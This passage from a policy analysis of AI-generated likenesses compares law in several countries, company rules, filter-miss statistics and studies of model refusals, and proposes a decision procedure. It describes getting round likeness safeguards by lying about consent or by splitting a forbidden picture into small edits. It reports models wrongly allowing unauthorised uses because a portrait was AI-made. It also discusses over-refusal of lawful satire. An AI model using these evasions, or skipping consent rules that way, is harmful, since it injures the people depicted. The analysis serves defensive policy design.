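| US false light | A highly offensive false impression | Usually no claim | Usually no claim |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | No | The duty remains | The deployer has met the duty |

### Why consent does not protect the public

Almost every rule in the table stops applying once the person depicted agrees. The reason is that likeness law protects that person, while a convincing fake can also deceive everyone who sees it. Rothman builds her classification of deepfakes around this difference. She asks whether the person authorised the fake and whether it deceives the public into taking it for a real recording, and she distinguishes four types:

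- **Unauthorised deepfakes** show real people who never agreed. "Heart on My Sleeve", a 2023 song that imitated Drake and The Weeknd, became a hit, and listeners thought it was a new release by the two artists.
- **Authorised deepfakes** have the person's permission. In the video for his song "Houdini", Eminem dances with a younger digital version of himself.
- **Deceptively authorised deepfakes** have permission only on paper, as the voice actors who sued Lovo say of their clones.
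- **Fictional deepfakes** show nobody real, like the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood.

Rothman thinks an authorised fake that deceives nobody should be presumed harmless, even if other performers lose work to it. She thinks the law should step in when an authorised fake does deceive people, because it harms the public as much as an unauthorised one would. She applies the same reasoning to fictional people whom viewers take for real. Most American publicity laws, she says, don't address this problem, since they allow deceptive uses as long as the rights holder has agreed.

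Benabou reaches a similar conclusion about intellectual property law in Europe. It doesn't require a performer who licenses a digital double to tell the audience that the double isn't real. She writes that the right holder's consent would "launder" the deepfake. Of the rules she discusses, only the AI Act requires disclosure in that case, and it places the duty on the deployer instead of the performer.

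Suppose a mayor asks a model for a realistic video of herself carrying a child out of a flooded house. She consents, so nobody's likeness right is at stake and Article 226-8 would not apply to her image, but the video would mislead voters about what she did during the flood. An older French press law might apply, because it punishes false news spread in bad faith that disturbs or could disturb public peace. The Ministère de la Justice's 2026 note mentions a journalist convicted in 2000 after he hired extras to act out an attack on police officers that had never happened. The extras had presumably agreed to appear, but their agreement did not protect readers from being misled. The mayor's video would probably not cause that kind of alarm, so it might be lawful despite misleading voters.

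A policy therefore needs a separate test for deception, even when everyone the product depicts has consented. The model could make the mayor's video with a prominent label, or suggest a campaign leaflet with a drawing of what she would do in a flood.

### What a label repairs

A label can correct a false belief. If people notice, understand and trust it, they no longer think that the bank manager made the recording, and they do not move their savings.

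Even then, the label has to correct the belief that misleads viewers. Rothman points out that viewers who know a video is fake may still think the person in it agreed to it or is sponsoring it. In the German case about Manfred Lehmann, Bruce Willis's dubbing voice, viewers would have learned from an "AI voice" label how the YouTuber made the narration, but not whether Lehmann supported the channel.

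Other injuries don't depend on anyone believing the fake is real. A boy who sends round a labelled video of a classmate wetting herself has humiliated her, and the label may even add to the joke. French law recognises this harm for sexual fakes, which Article 226-8-1 punishes even if they are labelled. A singer can also lose income to a clone of her voice, since fans may be happy to listen to it even when it is labelled "AI-generated". Neither New York's rule on dead performers nor the NO FAKES bill accepts a disclaimer as a defence.

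Labels also come off, even when nobody acts in bad faith. Anyone can crop out a line of text at the edge of a picture, and a spoken warning at the start of a recording is lost when someone shares only the middle. Christopher Kohls's mock Harris advertisement lost its parody label as soon as Elon Musk shared it. If most fakes carry labels, people may come to trust unlabeled pictures more, which would make a fake with its label removed more dangerous.

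### Whether viewers discount labelled fakes

Two recent sets of experiments suggest that labels only partly work. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) ran three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. The participants watched a deepfake of someone apparently confessing to a crime or a moral offence, and some first read a warning that the video was fake. When asked about the person's guilt, most of those warned still relied on the video's content, including people who said they believed the warning.

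That result is worrying for anyone whose face appears in a labelled confession. The researchers accept, however, that their framing of the task may explain some of it. People asked to judge guilt after watching a confession may assume they are meant to use the video, particularly if they have little other evidence. A voter who comes across a labelled clip in a feed has not been asked to judge anything, though she may also pay less attention to the label.

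*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) is more encouraging. In two survey experiments with 7,579 Americans in total, participants saw social media posts with misleading AI-generated images. Some labels explained how the image was made, while others warned that it might mislead. Every label reduced belief in the post's claim, but labels that only identified the content as AI-generated had little effect on how likely participants said they were to engage with the post.

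The two findings are compatible, because a label can make people on average less likely to believe a claim while leaving many of them with a worse opinion of the person shown. People may also share the picture despite the label, and the next viewer may see it without one. Labels are still worth using on a picture that will exist anyway, since a partial correction is better than none. But the two studies are a reason not to make a harmful picture on the assumption that a label will undo the harm. Rothman also warns that mandatory disclosures may have limited effect.

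### Using "obvious or disclosed" in a model policy

French law treats an obvious fake and a labelled one alike. A policy for AI models should prefer the obvious fake, because an absurd scene or a cartoon style usually survives cropping and reposting. The model should imagine a stranger who sees only the most convincing part of the picture, without the caption. If that stranger would still recognise it as invented, the picture needs no label to prevent deception, and satirists can keep the accompanying text deadpan.

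The same check helps with pictures that are only partly absurd. A photorealistic image of two party leaders shaking hands on the moon is obviously fake as a whole, but someone could crop it to the handshake and present it as proof of a secret deal. The model can draw the leaders in a comic style or put them in spacesuits that would show in any crop.

A label should be enough only where the policy already has a reason to allow a realistic depiction and the only remaining danger is that people will believe it is real. An actor who has enrolled his own face may want a realistic clip of himself as a Roman emperor, and a museum may want to show a long-dead scientist at work in her laboratory. The label should then be part of the picture or recording, placed where removing it would damage the result, and it should state what is invented. "This scene did not happen" is more informative than "made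 with AI", which could also describe a real photograph with a cleaned-up background. Provenance records hidden in the file can support a visible label, though they can also mislead the models that read them.

The model should give a user's promise to add a label later no more weight than an unsupported claim of consent, because it can't check the promise and the user may forget. A request to remove a label that the system has added to a realistic scene is a stronger warning sign. The model should refuse it unless the result would be obviously fictional without the label.

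This rule would prohibit the fabricated photograph of a politician's arrest even with a label. She has not consented to it, the scene is plausible, and experiments suggest that some viewers would think worse of her even after reading that it was fake. The rule would allow an unlabeled cartoon in which the police arrest her for stealing the punchline of a rival's speech.

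## What current AI policies say and how systems behave

OpenAI's rule on depicting real people comes close to the French offence for fabricated images. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit using someone's likeness, including a photorealistic image or a voice, "without their consent in ways that could confuse authenticity". A user breaks the rule only if the person hasn't consented and the depiction could be mistaken for authentic. A cartoon of the finance minister stuck in her tax form therefore doesn't need her consent, but a convincing fake photograph of her does. The rule applies equally to public figures and private individuals.

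The wording leaves unclear whether labeling a picture is enough to comply, though "could" suggests that the rule also covers confusion among people who receive a copy with the label cropped out. The rule doesn't cover pictures that humiliate someone without deceiving anyone. To prohibit a sexual cartoon of a classmate, OpenAI has to rely on its separate bans on harassment and non-consensual intimate content.

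The policies contain no exception for satire or news, so satire is allowed only where no prohibition covers it. One prohibition covers political campaigning. The mayor who wanted a fake video of herself rescuing a child has consented to it, so the likeness rule doesn't prohibit the video, but the campaigning ban probably does. The ban would probably also rule out an honest drawing for her leaflet. Users can appeal if they think OpenAI has enforced a policy wrongly.

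A second document, the Model Spec, describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. In October 2026 the company reorganised it around five values, including harm minimisation and faithfulness to human intent (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new text similar to the old in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases.

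That criticism is useful to anyone drafting a likeness rule. A request to undress a classmate is easy for any model to judge, so a model would learn more from an example about a realistic joke on a politician's drinking. General values don't settle whether to make the joke, and a company has its own reasons for caution. In the previous edition, for example, OpenAI (2025) listed protecting itself from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals.

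### OpenAI's opt-out for public figures

OpenAI tried to stop its earlier DALL·E models from producing any picture of a public figure. It relaxed this policy in March 2025, when it added image generation to GPT-4o. Under OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), users could depict adult public figures unless the picture broke another rule, such as those on erotic or hateful images. Public figures could opt out. The company named satire and political speech among the benefits. Willison, in *Introducing 4o image generation*, called the new policy much more permissive than DALL·E's.

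Joanne Jang, who led model behaviour at OpenAI, said the company did not want to decide who was "important enough" for special treatment, BGR reports. An opt-out list avoids that decision, but it lets a finance minister veto every cartoon of herself and does little for private people.

OpenAI had a much stricter rule for uploaded photographs. Its July 2025 help page, *Creating images and videos in line with our policies*, required explicit consent from any real person in a picture before a user edited it. A user was therefore allowed to request a picture of the minister by name, but not to add a hat to a photograph of her without her consent. Read literally, the page also required consent from everyone in a family photo before a user brightened it. Sora reversed the default for public figures and was supposed to block depictions of them unless they had enrolled.

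In October 2025 OpenAI replaced its separate rules with one set of policies for all its products. Neither the current version nor the 2026 system cards (the safety reports that accompany new image models) mention the opt-out list, so it is unclear whether a politician can still use it. The written rule for realistic pictures has moved back towards consent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, treats convincing deepfakes of real people, including political ones, as violations.

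### Rules at other companies

xAI's experience shows how little a written rule can achieve by itself. Its acceptable use policy of January 2025 already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people, but nearly a year later Grok was still undressing women on request.

Google's December 2024 policy on generative AI banned non-consensual intimate imagery and impersonation meant to deceive. Google could make exceptions for artistic, educational or documentary work, which gives satire some support but leaves the decision to Google. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's guidelines describe safeguards for celebrities that check both the prompt and the finished image.

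Anthropic's 2025 policy prohibited all sexually explicit content, so consent made no difference. Midjourney's terms at the time prohibited images for political campaigns, as OpenAI's terms do now.

### How often OpenAI's filters miss

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports tests of the company's filters using prompts written to provoke forbidden images, including violence and hate as well as deepfakes. The standard mode generated 3,112 images, and an automated grader judged that 685 broke the rules. The filters caught 658 of these (96.1 per cent) and missed 27.

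OpenAI also reports that 99.1 per cent of results were safe, but this includes the 2,427 images that never broke a rule. The difference between the overall safety score and the filters' catch rate is larger in "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons before it draws. Far fewer images were forbidden in that mode, 464 out of 6,944, but the filters missed 58 of them, or one in eight. The overall safety score was still 99.2 per cent. A drafter should ask for both the overall score and the share of forbidden images that the filters catch, because the overall score can be high even when the filters are weak.

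OpenAI reports that 1.09 per cent of test prompts for the main version of Images 2.5 produced a forbidden image that the user would have seen. The rate was 0.52 per cent for sexual content and 1.64 per cent for a mixed category that includes "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people", religious figures and attempts to get round the safeguards. OpenAI doesn't report a separate rate for likenesses. It warns that ordinary users send prompts like those in the test much less often, so the rates don't show how often forbidden images appear in normal use.

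### 1,809 prompts on 14 image models

Hoag and colleagues, most of whom work at Sony AI, ran a test in March 2026 with 201 subjects. These were 46 celebrities (including Taylor Swift, Elon Musk and the Korean actor Park Bo-gum), three groups of fictional characters, and company logos. The researchers wrote nine prompts for each subject, three that named it and six that only described its appearance.

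The team sent all 1,809 prompts to 14 image models and recorded every refusal. Another AI model, the detector, then checked the pictures for recognisable celebrities, characters or logos.

The three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, refused nothing. All 11 proprietary models refused something, but at very different rates.

| Model | Prompts refused | Prompts with a recognisable result |
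|---|---|---|
| Three open-weight models | 0% | 34–44% |
| Stability AI's three proprietary models | About 1% | 38–42% |
| Google Imagen 4 | 5% | 49% |
| OpenAI GPT Image 1 | 16% | 40% |
| Runway Gen-4 Image | 31% | 19% |
| Amazon Nova Canvas | 37% | 14% |
| Amazon Titan Image G2 | 50% | 17% |

The models generally refused more often when a request named its subject, but when they did not refuse, naming the subject made a recognisable picture more likely. They refused well-known subjects only about 1.2 times as often as lesser-known ones, a smaller difference than the researchers expected. However, this figure relies on another AI model's classification of which subjects were lesser-known.

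Celebrities had the second-lowest average refusal rate, after logos, yet they were by far the least likely subjects to appear recognisably. The most likely reason is that most of the prompts contained only a description, and descriptions of faces are usually vague. The one for the actor Daniel Craig mentioned a tall, lean man with short dark hair, blue eyes and a strong jaw. Thousands of men look like that, so nothing in the prompt would trigger a filter or lead the model to draw Craig in particular. Wonder Woman, by contrast, is easy to identify from her lasso and tiara.

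The paper's sample pictures illustrate the difference. In 56 attempts at Craig, the models refused 7 times, produced a recognisable Craig 19 times and produced somebody else 30 times. In 56 attempts at Wonder Woman, they refused 15 times and produced her 40 times.

Hoag and colleagues also suggest that developers may have removed celebrities from the training data, made the models unlearn celebrities' faces, or altered faces in finished pictures. An altered face protects the celebrity without a refusal, so a company's refusal rate can understate how much it protects people. The researchers couldn't distinguish between these explanations because they couldn't switch the safeguards off.

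### What the detector's score means

The results for recognisable pictures depend on a detector that makes many mistakes. In a separate check on 14,809 images labelled by people, its accuracy was 67.7 per cent, so it was wrong about nearly one image in three. Its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of its positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of real cases it finds), was 71.3 per cent.

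These two scores and the number of images of each kind imply a precision of about 61 per cent and a recall of about 86 per cent. The detector therefore found most of the images that showed the intended subject, but it also raised false alarms on nearly half of those that did not. Those images were unusually confusing because they came from searches and prompts for the same subjects. The false alarm rate must have been far lower for the described celebrities in the main test, where the detector flagged only 7 or 8 per cent of all attempts.

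The gap between Imagen 4's 49 per cent and Nova Canvas's 14 per cent is probably real, but a gap of three or four points may not be. The detector also recognises famous subjects more easily, so it may have missed some lesser-known faces. The refusal rates are more reliable because they come from the services' own error codes, although the codes do not give the reason for a refusal.

The prompts gave no purpose for the pictures. A picture of Daniel Craig might illustrate a film review or advertise a watch without his permission, so a refusal could be a false block or a correct decision. Neither column of the table therefore measures errors in a likeness policy. Amazon's high refusal rates show that its systems are stricter than the others, but not that they are better at telling lawful from unlawful requests.

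### Whether models follow a record of consent

A second study, *Consent as Continuing Governance* (Ren, 2026), did give a purpose. The only person in the photographs was Ren, a researcher at Singapore Management University, who had consented. Ren ran 1,014 trials in late November 2026 on five systems: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Qwen and Kimi. In each trial, the marketing team of an invented company wanted to use the portrait in either a conference programme or a skincare advertisement.

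Each request came with licence information, which had six versions in the main experiment. In four of them, the person had agreed to this use, refused it, agreed only to the other use, or agreed and later withdrawn consent. In the fifth there was no licence record, and in the sixth there was only the company's claim that "she told us verbally". In most trials the prompt also contained a rule that a likeness may be used only with valid authorisation for the stated purpose at that time. The system then had to allow the request, block it or ask for verification.

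With the rule in the prompt, the systems did not wrongly allow a request in any of the experiment's 540 trials without the person's valid consent. In the core set, they also allowed all 60 authorised requests. They differed mainly in how they handled missing or unverified consent. ChatGPT asked for verification in 23 of 24 such trials, while Kimi did so in only 5 and otherwise blocked the request. Both responses protect the person, but a customer who has permission needs a chance to prove it.

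Without the rule, the systems wrote the advertising material in 12 of 75 unauthorised trials. ChatGPT wrote nine of the 12, each time with a warning about the licence, but the company could still use the finished text. In five of the 12 cases, the only basis was the claim of verbal permission. No system complied in these trials when the person had refused or withdrawn consent.

A company should therefore state its consent rule in the instructions that accompany each request rather than assume that the model will apply it by default. However, the test was easier than real life because the licence record was short and explicit, nobody tried to argue the model out of its decision, and the systems produced text, not pictures.

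### When "AI-generated" makes a person disappear

In another experiment, Ren added a note about the origin of the portrait. One version was an ordinary photograph, and the other was a picture that ChatGPT had made from that photograph, in which the researcher was still recognisable.

With the rule in the prompt but no licence and no note, the systems allowed none of 29 requests. They allowed 5 of 30 when a note described where the picture came from, and 8 of 30 when the note also named the company as the copyright holder of the file. All 13 wrongly allowed requests involved the AI-made portrait. The system's reasoning each time was that an AI-generated picture does not show a real person, so the rule did not apply. Nine of the 13 answers also included a statement that the use was not authorised. Claude made none of these errors, and every system blocked the request when the record contained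 a refusal.

The error is to confuse a picture's origin with the identity of the person in it. A system that makes this mistake could treat the machine-readable mark that the EU's AI Act requires as permission to use somebody's face. The remedy is to state in the policy that it covers any depiction of an identifiable person, including edited and AI-generated ones. The model should also decide whom a picture shows before it considers how the picture was made.

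The systems made the opposite error in only 2 of the 174 trials where the person had validly agreed to the use. In both, Claude asked for verification instead of allowing the use because the record did not establish whose face the AI-made portrait showed.

### What zero errors in 540 trials can prove

If a system makes no errors in 540 trials, its true error rate could still be as high as roughly 0.6 per cent, at a 95 per cent confidence level. If the system wrongly allows a share *p* of unauthorised requests and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no error in 540 trials is (1 − *p*)⁵⁴⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.0055. At that rate, a service that received a million unauthorised requests would wrongly allow more than 5,000 of them.

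The real uncertainty is greater because the trials were not independent. Each combination of system, picture, licence and wording ran three times, so the 540 trials covered only 180 different situations. If the three repeats always gave the same answer, the upper limit would be about 1.7 per cent. That limit applies only to situations like those tested, and all the pictures showed the same face, so the study can't establish how the systems would treat a child or a celebrity. Ren therefore calls it a pilot and says it proves that the error about AI-made portraits exists but doesn't show how common it is.

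Ren also discloses involvement in a commercial project on the authorised use of artists' likenesses. An AI agent from Anthropic, which makes one of the tested systems, entered the prompts. Neither fact is likely to have changed the main results, because scoring them only required reading the system's decision. The results without the rule are less certain, since one person judged whether each answer complied.

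### Missing evidence on lawful satire

Ren's rule suits a marketing department, but it has no exception for satire, news or art. A system that followed it perfectly would also refuse the cartoon of the finance minister, since she has not authorised it. The low rate of false blocks therefore reflects only how often the system blocks uses that the person had licensed.

There is little published evidence on wrongly refused satire. OpenAI's 2026 system cards report how many forbidden images get through, but not how many lawful requests the filters stop. The card for Images 2.5 lists "religious satire" among the content to protect against. French law has no offence of blasphemy, and the First Amendment protects mockery of religion, so at least some of what OpenAI means to block is probably lawful in France and the US. The card gives no examples, so it is hard to tell how far the restriction goes.

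*Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (Grimm, 2026) describes one such refusal. In July 2022, Robert Grimm asked OpenAI's DALL·E 2 for a crucified pope in the style of the painter Francis Bacon, whose best-known subjects include popes and crucifixions. The system refused and warned that further violations could lead to the suspension of his account, but did not tell him which rule he had broken. OpenAI's policy at the time prohibited all political content and anything "shocking". The request was art more than satire, and OpenAI has since replaced both the model and the policy.

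Midjourney restricted political satire more deliberately. It let users depict many world leaders but blocked pictures of China's president, Xi Jinping. Its founder, David Holz, told users that letting people in China use the tool mattered more than users' ability to make satire. The company applied another country's limits to everyone, so users in Berlin and Chicago could not make satirical images of Xi that their own laws protect.

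These cases can't show how often current systems refuse lawful commentary. To find out, a company would need to test its system on requests that lawyers in each country consider lawful, including deadpan and tasteless ones, and publish how many it refuses. Without that figure, a company can improve its published safety results just by refusing more cartoons.

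## A decision procedure with worked cases

A company needs a procedure for deciding which refusals are right before it can measure how often its system wrongly refuses. Karabegovic cites a suggestion by the researchers Bart van der Sloot and Yvette Wagensveld that lawmakers consider a compulsory legitimacy test before citizens publish anything, because the main problem with deepfakes is enforcing the law afterwards. Making such a test a legal duty would come close to censorship. But a model has to decide before it draws anyway, and its refusal doesn't stop anyone from publishing a picture made elsewhere.

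### Eight checks in order

| Check | What the model does | Borrowed from | Departs from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the result show an identifiable person? | If not, make it | German law, where recognition by acquaintances is enough | *White*, under which a reminder of someone can be enough |
| 2. Is it sexual, or does it involve a child? | Refuse realistic sexual images of anyone real and sexual cartoons of private people. For a real child, allow little beyond ordinary edits | German protection of the intimate sphere | The EU ban, which accepts explicit consent and omits cartoons |
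| 3. Does a record of consent cover this use? | If so, go to check 7 | The French rule that consent covers only the agreed uses | Tennessee law, which lets people sell the right outright |
| 4. Is it advertising, or would it replace paid work? | Refuse without consent, except for a drawn joke about the person's own public conduct | The US right of publicity | The German *Lafontaine* ruling, which also allowed a photograph |
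| 5. Does the scene belong to the person's public role or a public debate? | If so, go to check 7 | The European test from *Von Hannover* | New York's "real relationship" test |
| 6. Is it plainly satire of a public role, or plainly fiction? | If so, go to check 7. If not, make harmless edits, ask about ordinary invented scenes and refuse the rest | The German method of separating message from form, and *Esra* | The US transformative use test |
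| 7. Would the invented part pass as a real recording? | Change the form, or add a label if belief is the only remaining danger | The word "obvious" in French Article 226-8 | The same article, which accepts a label in every case |
| 8. What can the model offer instead of refusing? | Suggest the nearest version that passes | The notice a French court ordered for the Sarkozy doll | The German ban on the whole of *Esra* |

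The procedure checks for sexual content before consent because no record of consent would change the answer. It checks consent next because the system can look it up. If there is no record of consent, the procedure continues, because otherwise a minister could block every caricature of herself by withholding consent.

Requests about private people usually reach the sixth check, where the model defaults to the consent rule for everyday pictures. The realism check comes late so that it also covers pictures whose subject has agreed, such as a fake picture of a mayor rescuing a child.

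For someone who died more than ten years ago, the model needs consent only for advertisements and new performances. It still refuses to depict the person in a degrading way.

### Six requests under three laws

The legal results below are likely if the user has no consent and posts the picture or video online, and if no evidence connects the minister with a bribe.

| Request | Germany | France | United States | Model's answer |
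|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photorealistic picture of a minister taking a bribe | Unlawful | An offence unless labelled | Probably defamatory unless clearly labelled | Refuse and offer a cartoon |
| Cartoon of the same minister as a baby | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful | Draw it |
| Uploaded photo of an ex-partner, changed to show her in a swimsuit | Unlawful | Unlawful | Depends on the state | Refuse |
| Actor endorsing a skin cream | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful in nearly every state | Ask for a record of consent, or offer an invented person |
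| Dead civil-rights leader giving an invented speech for a class | Probably lawful | Lawful unless it injures relatives | Probably lawful | Offer a drawn version, marked as imagined |
| Viral bystander in a new, embarrassing scene | Unlawful | Unlawful | Depends on the state | Refuse and offer an invented person |

Corruption in office is a matter of public debate, but the bribery picture makes a baseless accusation look like a photographed event. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026), a paper on the risks of realistic AI images, describes a similar case in which invented group portraits linked Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, and other public figures to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

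A label would change the legal result in France and probably in the United States, but the model should still refuse, because the label may disappear when people share the picture. A hidden watermark can't replace the label. Google's detector helped expose a hoax photograph of a hospitalised senator, but such a tool can't establish that a picture is real, since the picture may have come from another company's generator or lost its watermark. Instead of the requested picture, the model can draw lobbyists controlling the minister like a puppet, which expresses an opinion about how close she is to them. If a court had convicted her, the model could draw the handover as the judgment describes it.

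The baby cartoon is lawful in all three countries, but a filter for images of children might block it because of the nappy, even though the picture shows the adult minister's head on an invented body. The model should keep the baby clothed and draw the cartoon without a label. Karabegovic lists forms of satire that the European Court of Human Rights has recognised, including a painting, a fictitious interview and a monument disguised to mock it, and a minister drawn as a baby is not unusual compared with these. The answer changes if the user uploads a real photograph of the minister as a toddler and asks the model to alter it, because her childhood isn't part of her office.

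In the ex-partner's case, the words "my ex" show that the woman is real and suggest that she hasn't been asked. The edit would also show more of her body than the original photo. Ordinary swimwear falls outside the EU ban and probably outside the American takedown law for intimate images, so in the United States she would depend on state law. New York's publicity statute wouldn't help her, because her former partner isn't advertising anything.

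Her agreement to the original photo doesn't settle the matter in Europe. Consent under the GDPR covers a specific purpose, and legal scholars whom Karabegovic cites conclude that a recording made with consent may not automatically become material for a deepfake. Canada's privacy commissioner applied similar reasoning to companies in June 2026, finding that X and xAI had not obtained valid consent to use people's personal information for sexualised deepfakes, according to *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*. Both companies promised quarterly reports and yearly independent audits.

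A cartoon is not an alternative here because the user wants to see this woman's body. If the photo already shows her in a swimsuit on a beach, the model may brighten the photo or remove her from it. Many people want a former partner removed from their pictures.

All three laws forbid the skin-cream advertisement unless the actor has agreed. Rothman mentions fakes in which Tom Hanks appeared to advertise a dental plan and Taylor Swift to promote cookware. The request is harder to judge when a company says it already has the rights, and American courts have reached different results on this. The band No Doubt had agreed to appear in a video game, but a court let it sue because the game used its digital doubles in ways the contracts didn't cover. But in *Laws v. Sony Music*, a singer couldn't stop the reuse of her recording, because federal copyright law let the recording's owner license it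 without asking her again.

The model should therefore check whether the actor himself agreed to this advertisement, and give little weight to who owns the old footage. Even if he did agree, an invented line such as "I use it every night" could mislead customers about what he uses, so he should approve the words as well as the use of his face.

An invented person with good skin avoids the likeness problem, as long as the face doesn't start to resemble the actor's, but may create a duty to disclose. Since June 2026 a New York law has required advertisements to disclose "synthetic performers", which Ren describes as digitally created people who aren't recognisable as anyone real. The AI model should mention this duty when it offers to create one.

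The classroom speech is probably lawful in all three countries if the leader died long ago and the speech doesn't degrade him. His family may still object to attributing invented words to him, as Martin Luther King Jr.'s daughter did over Sora videos of her father. Rothman adds that living people also have an interest, because they may worry about how others will depict them after death.

A court could consider that a teacher showed the video once to thirty pupils. But the model can't confirm that there is a class, and a convincing clip could spread beyond it the same afternoon. The model should write the speech from views the leader is known to have held and offer a drawn animation with a narrator and the words "imagined speech" inside the picture. Pupils lose little, and can compare the result with a real recording. A realistic clone of his voice would mainly add the risk that somebody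 later quotes the speech as his.

Suppose the bystander is a man who dropped a tray of drinks behind a television reporter, and a user wants a realistic video of him dropping a coffin. Millions of people know his face, but his public role is limited to that accident. According to Karabegovic, the European Court of Human Rights held in *Rothe v. Austria* that protection of a person's image doesn't depend on fame, although it accepted the Austrian rulings in the newspaper's favour. Tennessee's law could apply to the coffin video, but New York's probably wouldn't.

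The user may point out that the original picture is free to use under a Creative Commons licence, which lets anyone adapt it. But that licence comes from the photographer, and Ginsburg and Austin note that its condition against implying endorsement protects the photographer, not the person in the picture. The model can instead put an invented waiter in the coffin scene or add a harmless caption to the original clip.

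### What decides when the laws disagree

A model can't settle these differences by working out which country's law applies, because that can depend on the person's nationality, which few prompts mention. In Treppoz's example, if Khaby Lame, an influencer living in Italy, had only Senegalese nationality, an Italian court would have to consult Senegalese law about a fake of him.

Possible harm is a more practical guide. The ex-partner and the bystander could suffer for years, so the stricter German and French results should apply to users everywhere. If a correction would repair the harm, the company can follow the more permissive law.

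The drawback of this choice is that a comedian in New York loses the coffin video, which was probably lawful there. That seems acceptable because the joke works almost as well with an invented waiter. It would not be acceptable for a joke about the governor, whose conduct is the point.

### What to offer instead of a refusal

The right alternative depends on which check the request failed. If realism is the only problem, the model can offer a drawing, as in the bribe case, or add a label if the subject has agreed. If the user needs a face but not a particular person's, the model can invent one. If only consent is missing, the model can ask whether the subject has agreed. A realistic sexual image of a real person has no acceptable substitute, so the model should decline.

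Ginsburg and Austin imagine someone who wants a video game in which their high school bully is repeatedly tortured. Refusing outright would deny the player a harmless revenge fantasy. The model can keep the plot and design a new bully with a different name, face and home town. The player will know whom the character stands for, but the real man's acquaintances shouldn't be able to tell.

The model should always tell the user what it has changed. If it replaced the actor in the skin-cream advertisement with a lookalike without saying so, the company might believe it had bought his endorsement, and the actor would have a new complaint. The model also should not offer a version that barely differs from the original request, such as the same bribery scene with the person's nose made slightly larger.

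Current systems don't ask questions consistently. In Ren's trials with missing or unverified consent, Qwen asked for verification in 6 of 24 cases with English prompts and 2 of 24 with Chinese prompts, and blocked the rest. Across the five systems, rewording the English prompt switched the usual answer between blocking and asking in 3 of 30 comparable situations. A company should test its procedure in several languages and phrasings.

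### Where the procedure breaks down

Some users will lie about consent. The procedure limits what they can get by lying, because the model never produces an advertisement, a cloned voice or a sexual image on the basis of an unsupported claim. It can still produce a picture of a colleague in a police uniform, which a spiteful user could send to the colleague's employer as proof that he impersonates officers. A user who learns that the model refused for lack of consent may also open a new conversation and claim to have it. The company can make this harder by storing refusals across conversations, but that means keeping records about people who have done nothing wrong.

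Users can also split a forbidden request into harmless-looking steps. Someone may ask for an invented politician taking an envelope, then request a different hairstyle, then glasses, until the picture shows the minister's face. The model has to repeat the identity check after every edit and on the finished picture, because no single instruction shows whom the user wants to depict.

Satire can lose its context when people share it outside the conversation. In a four-panel comic, the minister might accept a fat envelope in the third panel and find her own unpaid parking tickets in it in the fourth. Someone who posts the third panel alone turns a joke about parking into an accusation of bribery. Few people will take a drawing for evidence, but it can still feed a rumour. The model can put part of the joke in every panel, for example by printing "parking fines" on the envelope. It can't do this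 for deadpan text, which anyone can copy without the last line.

Fakes also do damage that checking individual pictures cannot prevent. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* observes that viewers may dismiss genuine pictures because they suspect manipulation. A minister who took a bribe could then dismiss a real photograph of it as fake.

The public-role check depends on the model knowing who people are, and fame varies by country. A model trained mostly on English text may mistake a talk-show host who is famous in Portugal for a private person and refuse to draw a mild cartoon of her. The model can ask the user what she is known for and search for confirmation. The user's location shouldn't matter, because a Norwegian may have good reasons to mock a Portuguese celebrity. Hoag and colleagues broke down their refusal rates by region and popularity together, and a company could do the same with its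 wrong refusals.

The opposite mistake, taking someone for a public figure they are not, is more dangerous. In two of Ren's trials, Gemini mistook the researcher's AI-made portrait for a specific public figure. It blocked both requests, but under this procedure the same mistake could lead a model to treat a private person as a politician and allow political cartoons of her. Resemblance alone should therefore never establish a public role. The user has to name the person, and the name has to fit the picture and the story.

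### Moving the threshold in 10,000 requests

Many of these checks give only a probability. Suppose a system gives each request a risk score from 0 to 100 and refuses every request at or above a chosen threshold. The figures below are illustrative. Out of 10,000 requests, the policy permits 9,000 and forbids 1,000.

| Refuse from a score of | False blocks (share of permitted requests) | False allows (share of forbidden requests) |
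|---|---|---|
| 80 | 90 (1%) | 300 (30%) |
| 50 | 450 (5%) | 100 (10%) |
| 20 | 1,800 (20%) | 20 (2%) |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 50 prevents 200 false allows and adds 360 false blocks, or 1.8 false blocks for each forbidden picture prevented. Lowering it again to 20 prevents only 80 more false allows and adds 1,350 false blocks, or about 17 for each picture prevented. The ratio rises because the remaining forbidden requests look so much like permitted ones that the system has to refuse many permitted requests to block them.

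The best threshold depends on how much worse one error is than the other. If a false allow does as much harm as *w* false blocks, the total harm is the number of false blocks plus *w* times the number of false allows. With these figures, a threshold of 80 does the least harm when *w* is below 1.8, 50 when *w* is between 1.8 and about 17, and 20 when *w* is higher.

A company therefore shouldn't use one threshold for all requests. For cartoons of politicians, *w* might be close to 1, since a wrong refusal suppresses political speech and a tasteless drawing does limited damage. For requests to undress a real person, it could easily be 100, because victims can seldom undo the harm in court. Karabegovic points out that posters are often anonymous or abroad, and that a lawsuit can draw more attention to the fake.

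The right threshold also depends on the share of requests that are forbidden. If the policy forbade only 100 of the 10,000 requests and the error rates stayed the same, lowering the threshold from 50 to 20 would prevent 8 forbidden pictures and add 1,485 false blocks, or about 186 for each picture prevented. A threshold tuned on a test set full of abusive prompts will therefore be far too strict for ordinary users.

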